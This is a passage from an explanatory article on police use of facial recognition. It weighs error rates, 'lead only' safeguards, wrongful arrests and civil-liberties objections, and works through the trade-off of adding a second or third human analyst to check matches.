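| Judge's approval of a search | Unjustified searches | Mistaken matches | Court time and delay |
| Ban | All errors that begin with a face search | Mistakes by witnesses and other sources | All correct leads from face searches |

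### What better evidence could settle

Police and the Home Office argue that trained review and ordinary investigation are enough. Detectives have always worked from weak leads, and if one arrests somebody without checking, the obvious remedy is to train or discipline that detective. By November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, despite more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. This is weak evidence, because inspectors found that many forces lacked good records of what happened after each search. Biometric Update, a trade news site, says the technology can be useful with proper rules, but notes that police haven't always followed them.

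Researchers such as Clare Garvie want police to know how often the whole process goes wrong, as they would expect of a forensic method. Nobody could measure an error rate for anonymous tips, because each caller is different, but a police force repeats much the same search thousands of times and can measure the results. The National Physical Laboratory's tests did not include the people who check the software's candidates, so they cover only part of the process.

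Civil liberties groups argue that police have already failed to make "lead only" rules work. The warning on the state police's sheet didn't protect Robert Williams, and a written order didn't protect Robert Dillon. A new safeguard would depend on officers like those who ignored the old ones. Ramis Wadood of the ACLU told BridgeDetroit that Detroit's stricter rules were having their intended effect, but that the number of searches "should be zero". But Big Brother Watch accepts that there may be a place for searches after a crime if the law limits them as it limits DNA and fingerprints.

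Part of this dispute is about facts. Wadood says studies have shown the technology to be unreliable, especially for people with darker skin. The Idemia results suggest that this needn't be true of newer software with clear pictures, and a test on real surveillance stills would show whether those results hold for police work. Better records could also show how many correct matches a strict threshold excludes and how often officers act without checking.

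The last of these matters a great deal to the value of a second analyst. In the earlier calculation, requiring two blind analysts to agree blocked 88 more wrong leads than one analyst did, and lost 58 right ones. Suppose that investigating officers would have caught 95% of those wrong leads before making an arrest. The second analyst would then prevent

88 × 0.05 = 4.4 wrongful arrests,

at a price of 58 / 4.4 ≈ 13 lost offenders for each one. If officers would have caught only half, the price falls to about 1.3. (Both figures assume that police would have arrested all 58 offenders and couldn't find them any other way.)

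Research could replace these invented rates with real ones, but it couldn't settle how many unsolved crimes are worth accepting to keep one innocent person out of jail. Someone might accept 13 unsolved phone thefts but not 13 unsolved murders. Under these assumptions, adding a third analyst would avoid that choice, because three analysts would keep more right leads and fewer wrong ones than one would. Part of the argument is therefore about how much police should spend.
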